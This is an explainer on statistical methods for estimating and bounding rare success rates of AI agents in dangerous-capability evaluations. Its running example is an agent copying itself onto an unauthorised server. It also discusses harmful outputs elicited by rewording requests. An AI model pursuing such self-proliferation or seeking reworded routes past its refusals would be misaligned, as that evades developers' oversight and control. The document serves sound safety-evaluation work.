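# Estimating and bounding very low success rates of AI models

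## What a one-in-a-million success rate means and why it is hard to measure

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually tests whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. Often the model fails every time. This probably means that success is uncommon, but the chance could still be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters once people run the model millions of times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate chances too small to observe directly. Many of their methods come from fields such as reliability engineering, which has long studied rare failures.

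### The basic terms

One task that worries safety researchers is an AI system getting a copy of itself running on a server that nobody has authorised. The system has to get money, rent a machine, install its own software there and start it. Such a system is an agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. One complete attempt at the task is a trial. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the trial succeeded. These definitions follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, fairly closely.

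The success rate, p, is the probability that one trial succeeds. It is specific to a model, its set-up, and the task or source of tasks it faces. Giving the agent a better browser or twice the time changes p.

The obvious way to estimate the success rate p is to run trials and divide the number of successes by the number of trials. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, note that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The problem is its variance, which is how much the estimates scatter when different people repeat the method. Suppose that p is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and that a thousand teams each run a thousand trials. About 999 teams see no successes and report a rate of zero. About one team sees a single success and reports one in a thousand, which is a thousand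 times too high. The average over all the teams is the correct one in a million, but no team's own estimate is close to it.

More trials would help, but a team needs a million of them on average to see its first success. Until then it has seen zero successes, which is very little information about how small p is. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

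An estimate of the success rate p is a best guess, which may be too high or too low. An upper bound is a value that p does not exceed, and a lower bound is a value that p does not fall below. Either bound may be proved or may hold with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the procedure gives a wrong bound in at most 5% of repetitions.

Lower bounds are much easier to obtain than upper bounds. If an evaluator finds one harmful text that the model would write with probability 10⁻⁹, the rate of harmful output is at least 10⁻⁹, whatever else the model might write. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtain lower bounds by searching for such texts and adding up their probabilities. To prove an upper bound of one in a million in the same way, they would have to check texts that account for all but a millionth of the total probability.

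### What happens over many attempts

If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number of successes is np. When p is one in a million and n is a million, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The two differ because the expected number is an average over cases with no successes (about 37% of the time), exactly one (about 37%), and two or more (about 26%).

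| Independent attempts at p = 10⁻⁶ | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The first row is roughly the scale at which models are tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an example in which a million queries a day, at a rate of one in a million, produce one harmful output a day on average. For the server task, however, the relevant n is the number of times somebody sets an agent to do it, which is a small fraction of all traffic.

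The 63% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, although the expected number of successes does not. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. One is a hidden cause that all attempts share. For example, the server task might work only if a certain hosting company has stopped checking identities. In the extreme case, a million attempts either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is one in a million, the same as for a single attempt.

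Saved progress has the opposite effect, and for agents it may be the more worrying of the two. Suppose each of the four steps in the server task succeeds one time in 32. A trial that must pass all four in a row then succeeds about once in a million, so an agent that starts over after every failure needs about a million trials. But some progress can survive a failure, such as money in an account or a rented machine. An agent that keeps each completed step needs 32 tries per step on average, or 128 in all, even though its chance of passing all four in a row is still about one in a million.

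### Two sources of chance

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and drawing one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. The prompt also varies by chance. Users phrase the same request in countless ways, and any test set contains only a small sample of those phrasings.

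Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models, and their results give a sense of how much each source can matter. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. That rose to 74% when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge graded the answers, and its mistakes could add up over so many. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Such mistakes are probably not the main explanation for the 74%, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% under the same judge.

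They then had a different model reword each request 25 times without any attempt at trickery. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated elicitation probability in Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The second figure is for the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so a typical shift is smaller, but someone who wants the harmful answer will keep whichever wording works.

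The success rate over a population of prompts is the average of their elicitation probabilities, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose that in one model every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, while in a second model, one prompt in a million produces it every time and the rest never do. The success rate for a randomly drawn prompt is 10⁻⁶ in both. Repeating an ordinary prompt a million times will probably produce the harmful answer at least once in the first model, but never in the second. If someone finds the second model's bad prompt and posts it online, the success rate among people who use it will be 100%.

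Rare outputs depend on two sources of chance, the prompt and the model's random sampling, and a method that measures one does not automatically measure the other. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare output, so their estimate applies only to that wording. Wu and Hilton draw prompts at random but make the model deterministic, so that it always gives its most probable next token. Their estimate covers a population of prompts but leaves out the randomness in the model's response to each one. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an evaluator needs a sample of prompts and a good estimate for each.

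The distinction is useful at ordinary success rates too. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a statistical manual for evaluators and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their results varied more between questions. They were less consistent on any one question about logical validity.

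### Being unable and being unwilling

The server task has a low success rate because it is difficult, and a mistake at any step can ruin the rest. The insulting answers in the rewording experiment are rare because the model's training makes it decline to write them, though it could do so easily. Evaluators use "capability" for what a model would usually manage if it tried, and "propensity" for what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that could instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents under pressure use harmful tools, found that capability and propensity were largely decoupled.

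A success rate of 10⁻⁶ means different things depending on whether difficulty or refusal keeps it low. Better tools or a larger computing budget may raise a rate kept low by difficulty, while a change of wording may be enough to raise one kept low by refusal. The cause also affects how far a method's past results apply to other tasks. Angell and colleagues tested their method on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering, so its success there is only indirect evidence of how well it would work on a task in which an agent takes hundreds of actions.

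A score of zero is also hard to interpret. If an agent declines the server task at the outset, the result doesn't show whether it could have completed the task. Or the task may be broken. Anthropic warns engineers that this is the most common reason for the strongest models to score zero over many trials. Somebody will probably fix such a fault in product development, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, people may mistake the zero for evidence that the model lacks the capability.

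### How the question arose

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation, the family of tasks that the server example belongs to. Their agents failed some of these tasks every time. The researchers used a series of fallback methods instead of just reporting zero successes. They measured success on separate stages of the task, then measured how much help the agent needed from a human expert, and finally computed the probability that the model would write out a human's solution unaided.

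In July 2024, Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues published *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They tested the stage method and the expert method on ten tasks of their own and found that both tended to underestimate the success rate. They concluded that, apart from running the whole task, no method they had examined could reliably estimate or bound the success rate on realistic tasks. Running the whole task was impractical because it could mean repeating a job of several hours hundreds of thousands of times, so they asked readers for methods that could reliably assign a rate such as 10⁻⁷.

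Their own check did not come near that level. With 100 runs per task, they could compare the methods only where the agent succeeded reasonably often, and the measured rates ranged from 1% to 96%. Methods for estimating rare events are hard to check because doing so requires the true rate, and measuring that takes the enormous number of trials the method is supposed to save. Wu and Hilton got around this by running tiny models, with at most four layers, on more than four billion random inputs each. This gave them reliable true values down to about 10⁻⁹, but the models were far simpler than any that people worry about.

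The request remains unmet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not in general rule out a given harmful capability, and listed efficient ways of detecting rare capabilities among the methods still needed. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues had suggested using weighted ensemble sampling, which repeatedly shifts effort towards the attempts that look most promising. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied it to text written by language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

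### Why an estimate that is too low is the dangerous one

Suppose a developer expects a million attempts at the server task and will release the agent only if the expected number of successes is below one in a hundred, which requires a success rate below 10⁻⁸. An evaluator estimates the rate at 10⁻⁹, and the developer releases the agent. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Overestimating the rate would instead have delayed the release or led the developer to pay for unnecessary safeguards, but the developer can recover from those losses.

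The decision therefore calls for an upper bound. A high enough lower bound can justify stopping a release, but no lower bound can justify going ahead. Knowing that an estimate is unbiased doesn't help much either, since the thousand teams above all used an unbiased method and 999 of them got estimates that were too low. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how often their forecasts fall below the true value as well as how far off they are, because forecasts that are too low give developers "a false sense of security".

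An upper bound also applies only to the agent that the evaluator tested. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *More compute, more capability* that most evaluations cap the computing an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. If the agent could not complete the server task within the test's computing budget, the bound does not apply to a user who pays for ten times as much computing.

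## Counting successes and the number of trials an upper bound needs

The simplest upper bound comes from a series of trials in which the agent never succeeds. If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose an agent fails the server task 1,000 times. With a 1% success rate, the chance of that result would be about 0.004%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. But with a 0.1% rate the chance would be 37%, so the failures don't rule that rate out.

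The upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to α, the risk of error that the evaluator accepts (0.05 for 95% confidence). Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p gives:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For small rates, this bound is very close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand failed trials give an upper bound of 0.3%, even if the agent's true rate is zero. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 successes.

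The same formula gives the number of failed trials that an evaluator needs for a chosen bound.

| Upper bound on p | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Time for the 95% bound, with two-hour trials run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 25 days |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 680 years |

Raising the confidence level of an upper bound from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

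Running a thousand copies of an agent at once would cut the 680 years to about eight months, but the total cost would stay the same. At a modest, hypothetical price of $5 a trial, a bound of 10⁻⁶ would cost $15 million, and the 10⁻⁸ that the developer in the previous section wanted would cost $1.5 billion. Counting is much more practical when each trial is a single short answer. Angell and colleagues, for example, sampled more than three million answers in their test of harmful requests.

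### When some trials succeed

An agent whose true success rate is below the target can still fail a test that allows no successes. If its true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the target in the last row of the table, it will succeed at least once in three million trials about 78% of the time. The evaluator then needs a bound that allows for a few successes.

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose the agent succeeds x times in n trials. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer successes would have a chance of only 2.5%:

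Σ (from k = 0 to x) of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which the chance of x or more successes is 2.5%. Two successes in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 0.2% and an interval from about 0.02% to 0.72%.

An evaluator who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% error on the upper side. With no successes, the equation then reduces to the formula above. Nazeri and colleagues split the error between the two sides even when there are no successes, which gives 3.7/n instead of 3/n at 95% confidence. Published bounds are therefore not always directly comparable.

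Each success increases the number of trials needed for a given bound. A one-sided 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶ needs about 4.7 million trials if one of them succeeds and 6.3 million if two do. The evaluator also has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a team plans three million trials, sees one success, and extends the test to 4.7 million, accepting the agent if there are no more successes. A team that always follows this policy has about a 7.6% chance of accepting an agent whose true rate is just above 10⁻⁶, instead of the intended 5%.

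Nazeri and colleagues tested these intervals on a real model by giving it one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). At the lower temperature they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At the higher one they saw four, and the bounds jumped as these appeared.

### What the count assumes

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent, the agent stays the same, the grader recognises every success, and the test tasks come from the population of interest. More trials do not help when one of these assumptions is false.

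Independence fails if all the trials share a hidden cause, such as one hosting company's identity checks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out how much this can matter for safety software. The rare event there is a software failure, which corresponds to an agent's success here. In the paper's extreme case, every test repeats the outcome of the first. Software that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, however long it is.

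They also considered an assessor who mostly believes that the tests are independent but sees a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. It fell because even quite reliable software will eventually fail one of a long series of independent tests, so an extremely long clean record starts to look like a sign that the tests all share one outcome.

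A similar problem arises when an evaluator runs many trials on few tasks. Suppose an agent fails all 300 trials on each of ten randomly chosen tasks. Those 3,000 failures show, at 95% confidence, that its average success rate on these ten tasks is at most 0.1%. The upper bound for the whole population of tasks is much higher, at 26%, because even if the agent always completed 26% of the population, ten randomly chosen tasks would include none of those about 5% of the time. If the agent had instead failed one trial on each of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, the bound for the population would have been 0.1%.

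In practice people often write test tasks by hand, because a realistic task takes work to build. Even the 26% figure is then unjustified, because it assumes the tasks were drawn at random.

The agent may also change during testing, because the developer will probably retrain it and test it again if it succeeds at a dangerous task. The more cautious way to count is to keep that success on the record and assume that the retraining changed nothing, rather than start again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an earlier result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright on the same choice for software that is repaired after a failure. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, software with no failures needs to pass 4,602 tests. One failure raises the total to 9,229, and two raise it to 13,855.

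Evidence from an earlier version or another setting may reduce the number of new trials needed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting replace about 120 in another. This figure relies on a prior belief that the vehicle is probably no worse in the new setting, which has fewer adverse scenarios. A new AI model is often more capable than the last one, so it would be hard to defend the corresponding belief that its success rate is probably no higher.

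What the evaluator records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They find that a log that omits the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Similarly, a count of an agent's failed trials that doesn't separate them by type mixes refusals with real attempts.

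### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Some aircraft systems are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior view of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours of testing without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the observer has only an even chance of seeing the same length of failure-free operation again. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

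Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
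| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too little evidence to conclude much. A test that would rarely reject a good system or accept one ten times worse needed three failures, which meant 342 years of testing with 10,000 copies of the system.

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of an aircraft system. AI agents are much easier to copy, so money limits the test more than time does. Butler and Finelli also noted that a system is easier to measure if it handles inputs rarely in use but quickly in a test. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Tests of single answers from a language model have some of this advantage, but tests of an agent that needs two hours per trial do not.

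Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach very low failure rates by repairing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. On the fitted trend, the program would reach their target of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

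Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A developer who retrains a model after every harmful answer will probably find the common kinds of harmful answer first too.

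Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of one another, the chance of two failing in the same hour would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. The same problem arises when a developer uses two safeguards that each miss one attack in a thousand. Both would miss the same attack one time in a million only if their misses were independent.

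Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show, though later writers often credited them with one. They wrote that the limit depends on how much testing somebody can pay for, and that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But they added that in such tests, errors in the test equipment or the grader may matter more than the number of trials.

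### What a prior argument can add

An evaluator usually knows something about an agent before testing it, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test result. The evaluator gives each possible success rate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed result at that rate, and rescales the products so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Confidence then means the probability the evaluator gives to the claim itself, rather than an error rate over repeated tests as above.

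Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the success rate is at most 10⁻⁶, and the agent then fails 500 trials. How much the trials help depends on what the rate would be if the assessor is wrong. The table shows four possible values for that rate. In each case, that value has a prior probability of 10%, and a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ has the other 90%.

| Rate if the assessor is wrong | Chance of 500 failures at that rate | Probability that the assessor is wrong, after the trials | Expected success rate, after the trials |
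|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.7% | 0.07% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 61% | 6.3% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 9.6% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.5% | 9.96% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Failing all 500 trials nearly rules out a success rate of 10⁻², but it is almost no evidence against a rate of 10⁻⁵, because an agent with that rate would almost certainly fail 500 times in a row anyway. If 10⁻⁵ is the realistic alternative, the assessor's confidence in the bound of 10⁻⁶ stays at about 90% after the trials, so it comes almost entirely from the prior.

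The assessor may not know how to divide the remaining 10% among these alternatives. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this situation, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, here the 90%. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst answer among all those consistent with that statement.

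Before any trials, the worst case is that the agent always succeeds if the assessor is wrong, so the expected success rate is about 10%. After 500 failures, the agent can't have a 100% success rate. The worst case is now that the agent succeeds about once in 480 attempts if the assessor is wrong. That rate is high enough to raise the expected success rate but low enough to have a reasonable chance of producing no successes in 500 trials. The expected success rate is then 8 × 10⁻⁵, or 80 successes in a million attempts. This is more than a thousand times lower than before the trials, but still 80 times the rate that the assessor thought likely.

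In this example the worst-case expected rate is about 10⁻⁶ + 0.04/n, so 40,000 failed trials would bring it down to 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is far fewer than three million trials, although an expected rate is weaker information than an upper bound.

By contrast, the guaranteed confidence in the bound itself stays at 90% however many trials the agent fails. If the claim is that p is at most 10⁻⁶, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 10⁻⁶, too close to distinguish from 10⁻⁶ in any realistic number of trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out more generally that a prior conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

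The prior helps more when the claim is looser. Suppose the assessor still has 90% prior confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁶, but only needs 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴. If the prior is justified, about 7,500 failed trials are enough, compared with about 30,000 under the rule of three.

A prior that looks neutral can also have a large effect. A uniform prior treats every success rate between zero and one as equally likely, so before any trials it gives a rate below 10⁻⁶ only a one-in-a-million chance. After 1,000 failed trials, an assessor with this prior should still assign 99.9% probability to at least one success in the next million attempts. In other cases, a uniform prior can be too optimistic about reliability. Salako and Muhammad (2025) replaced it with the worst-case prior among those sharing a few of its features, and the number of failure-free tests needed to support one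 claim about future reliability rose from 4,602 to 46,861.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how strong a prior may need to be. Suppose an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the median time to failure is a million hours. Before the test began, the observer must already have given the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test added very little to their confidence.

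They also considered the developers' track record. If all n products of a method have been satisfactory, and the observer started with no view of the method, the probability that the next product is satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, assuming the next product resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because developers build new models largely to do things the previous ones could not.

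For some software, an assessor can argue that the failure rate is exactly zero, perhaps because the program is simple and somebody has verified it. Bishop and colleagues show that even a modest prior probability of perfection lets the worst-case rate keep falling as tests without failures accumulate, instead of stopping at the assessor's initial bound. This argument is much harder to make for a language model because its probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, observes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance before use, which makes the tests more important.

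Even careful prior arguments can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, which both went through costly safety assessments before they operated. An assessor who claims 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁶ should expect to be wrong one time in ten, and 500 failed trials will usually not show whether a particular claim is one of the wrong ones.

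## Splitting a task into stages and guiding the agent with an expert

An agent that completes the server task once in a million trials may pass each part of it fairly often. If the task has four steps and the agent passes each of them once in 32 tries, as in the earlier example, an evaluator can measure the four rates separately and multiply them. This takes a few thousand short trials instead of millions of long ones. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method as their first fallback and help from a human expert as their second.

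Both methods save trials by assuming something about how an agent can succeed, and these assumptions usually matter more than the number of trials.

### Multiplying pass rates

Phuong and colleagues call the parts milestones. A milestone is a subtask that the evaluator takes to be necessary, so that every successful trial completes all the milestones in the same order. The four steps of the server task could serve as milestones. The success rate is then a product:

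p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁, M₂) × P(M₄ | M₁, M₂, M₃)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the agent completes the second milestone, given that it has completed the first. The factors in the formula are the milestones' pass rates. The formula is exact if the milestones are necessary and ordered, and if the evaluator measures each pass rate from the states the agent would have reached by itself.

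To measure the pass rate on the second milestone, an evaluator has to start the agent with the first milestone already complete. Phuong and colleagues started it from a solution written by a person. Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own work. They ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone and saved every successful attempt, along with the number of messages the agent had left. They then ran 100 trials of the second milestone, starting each from a randomly chosen saved attempt, and repeated this process for every later milestone.

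Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so its success rate is 1 in 400. With 100 complete trials, there is a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of the trials fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. If the evaluator instead runs 100 trials on each milestone, the chance of seeing no passes on at least one of them is only about 1%.

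For N trials per milestone and pass rates p₁ to pₖ, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is:

[1 + (1 − p₁)/(Np₁)] × … × [1 + (1 − pₖ)/(Npₖ)] − 1

In the example, the staged test's variance is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 9.6 times smaller than the 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 complete trials (the researchers' own simulation gave 9.5). The two tests take about the same amount of work if every trial runs to its full length, since each milestone is half the task. If the evaluator stops a trial as soon as it fails, complete trials take less work, and for the same total work the staged test's variance is only about five times smaller.

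The gain is much larger for rare successes. The table shows how many trials each milestone needs when the success rate is one in a million, all milestones are equally hard, and the evaluator wants an estimate whose standard deviation is half the true rate.

| Milestones | Pass rate of each | Trials per milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the whole task) | 0.0001% | 4 million |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8,500 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 530 |
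| 8 | 18% | 160 |
| 16 | 42% | 100 |

The first few splits provide most of the saving. Statisticians call the general idea multilevel splitting, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a more automatic version of it to language models.

### A bound of one in a million from 300 failures

Milestones can also give an upper bound when the agent never passes any of them. Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent fails all 100 trials at each. If the evaluator splits the 5% risk of error equally between the three, the upper bound on each pass rate is about 4%. All three bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, so the success rate is at most 0.04³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. To get the same bound from complete trials, the evaluator would need close to 50,000 failures.

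Even this bound is higher than it needs to be. If all three pass rates were 4%, the chance of 300 failures would be about one in 200,000, far below 5%. The evaluator can instead find the pass rates with the largest product that still give 300 failures a 5% chance. These are about 1% each, so the upper bound on the success rate falls to 10⁻⁶. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this reasoning, but require the evaluator to fix the number of trials in advance and to claim nothing if any trial succeeds.

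So 300 short trials give the same bound as three million complete ones. The rest of the evidence comes from the assumption that the agent can't succeed without passing all three milestones. Suppose a route the evaluator didn't list works once in 1,000 trials. The true rate is at least 10⁻³, which is about 15 times the first bound and 1,000 times the second. For the server task, the route might be a leaked password to a machine that is already running, so the agent needs no money and rents nothing. Trials of the listed milestones would probably not reveal this route, because they start and end at points the evaluator chose. Even 100 complete trials would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

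A missing route also matters more when success is rare. A route that adds one percentage point would raise a success rate from 90% to 91%, or from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

The product can also be wrong when one hidden condition affects every milestone. Suppose a hosting company's checks are down one day in 100. On those days the agent passes all three milestones, and on other days it passes none. An evaluator who tests each milestone on randomly chosen days will measure pass rates of about 1% and multiply them to get a success rate of one in a million. The true rate is 1%, because the agent passes all three milestones on the same days.

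Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than its measured pass rate there, whatever happened earlier. The test results cannot show whether that assumption holds. They note that without some limit of this kind on how the milestones depend on each other, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole task.

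Forecasters make a similar mistake. The article *multiple stage fallacy* describes how someone can make almost any outcome look very unlikely by listing the stages it needs, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. It criticises Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's chances of nomination, which gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, even if he had passed the first four. But a candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, an agent that has passed the early milestones is probably having one of its better runs.

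### Priors and saved progress

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the bound, with ten trials per milestone and a uniform prior on each pass rate. One of their tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 trials, and the team reported an upper bound below one in 2,700.

Part of that low figure comes from the prior. A uniform prior gives each pass rate an average of one half before any trials, so a task with four milestones starts with an expected success rate of one in 16. With 20 milestones, the expected rate would start at about one in a million. An evaluator with this prior could lower the estimate just by dividing the task into more milestones.

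Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the 40 failures to calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many times the agent could try while keeping its chance of any success below 1%. The limit depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. It is 166 complete trials if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten attempts, each at a single milestone, if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

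The difference is much larger for heavier use. Suppose a task has four milestones, agents will make a million attempts at single milestones, and the developer accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of any success. At the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed milestone trials if agents start over after every failure, and about 16 million if they keep their progress. The method therefore needs few trials mainly when a failure wipes out earlier work, which it often doesn't in the server task.

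### Where each trial starts

Starting the agent from a person's solution to the first milestone can raise or lower its pass rate on the next one. The person's solution is usually cleaner than the agent's own, which may make the next milestone easier, but it may also contain code that the agent would not have written and does not handle well. Højmark and colleagues saw errors in both directions in early experiments.

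Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much an error-free history can help. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even very large models made more new errors at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. With a fully correct record, the largest models were almost perfect.

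An evaluator who starts such a model from a human-written solution would therefore overestimate its later pass rates. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. Most current agents use models that reason, so this may be a smaller problem now.

Starting from the agent's own successes avoids this mismatch, but the agent may have very few. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to edit a program, run it, and edit it again. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

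The agent succeeded in one of 100 complete trials, and the researchers treated 1% as the true rate. Compared with that rate, one estimate was ten times too low and the other four times too high. But one success in 100 trials is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so this test can't reliably show which starting point was better.

An agent's state also includes the files and programs on its machine, which are harder to restore than a transcript. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from points in their own failed runs. They repeated each recorded command on a fresh copy of the machine and compared the results with the original at every step. About three quarters of the runs passed this check, and the others failed because they printed values that changed each time.

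The restarted agents had only as many steps as the original agent had left, and 31% of the restarts ran out of steps. An evaluator who resets the step limit at each milestone would remove some of these failures and so overestimate the pass rates. The researchers also needed 331 restarts on average to trace how the chance of success changed over a single run.

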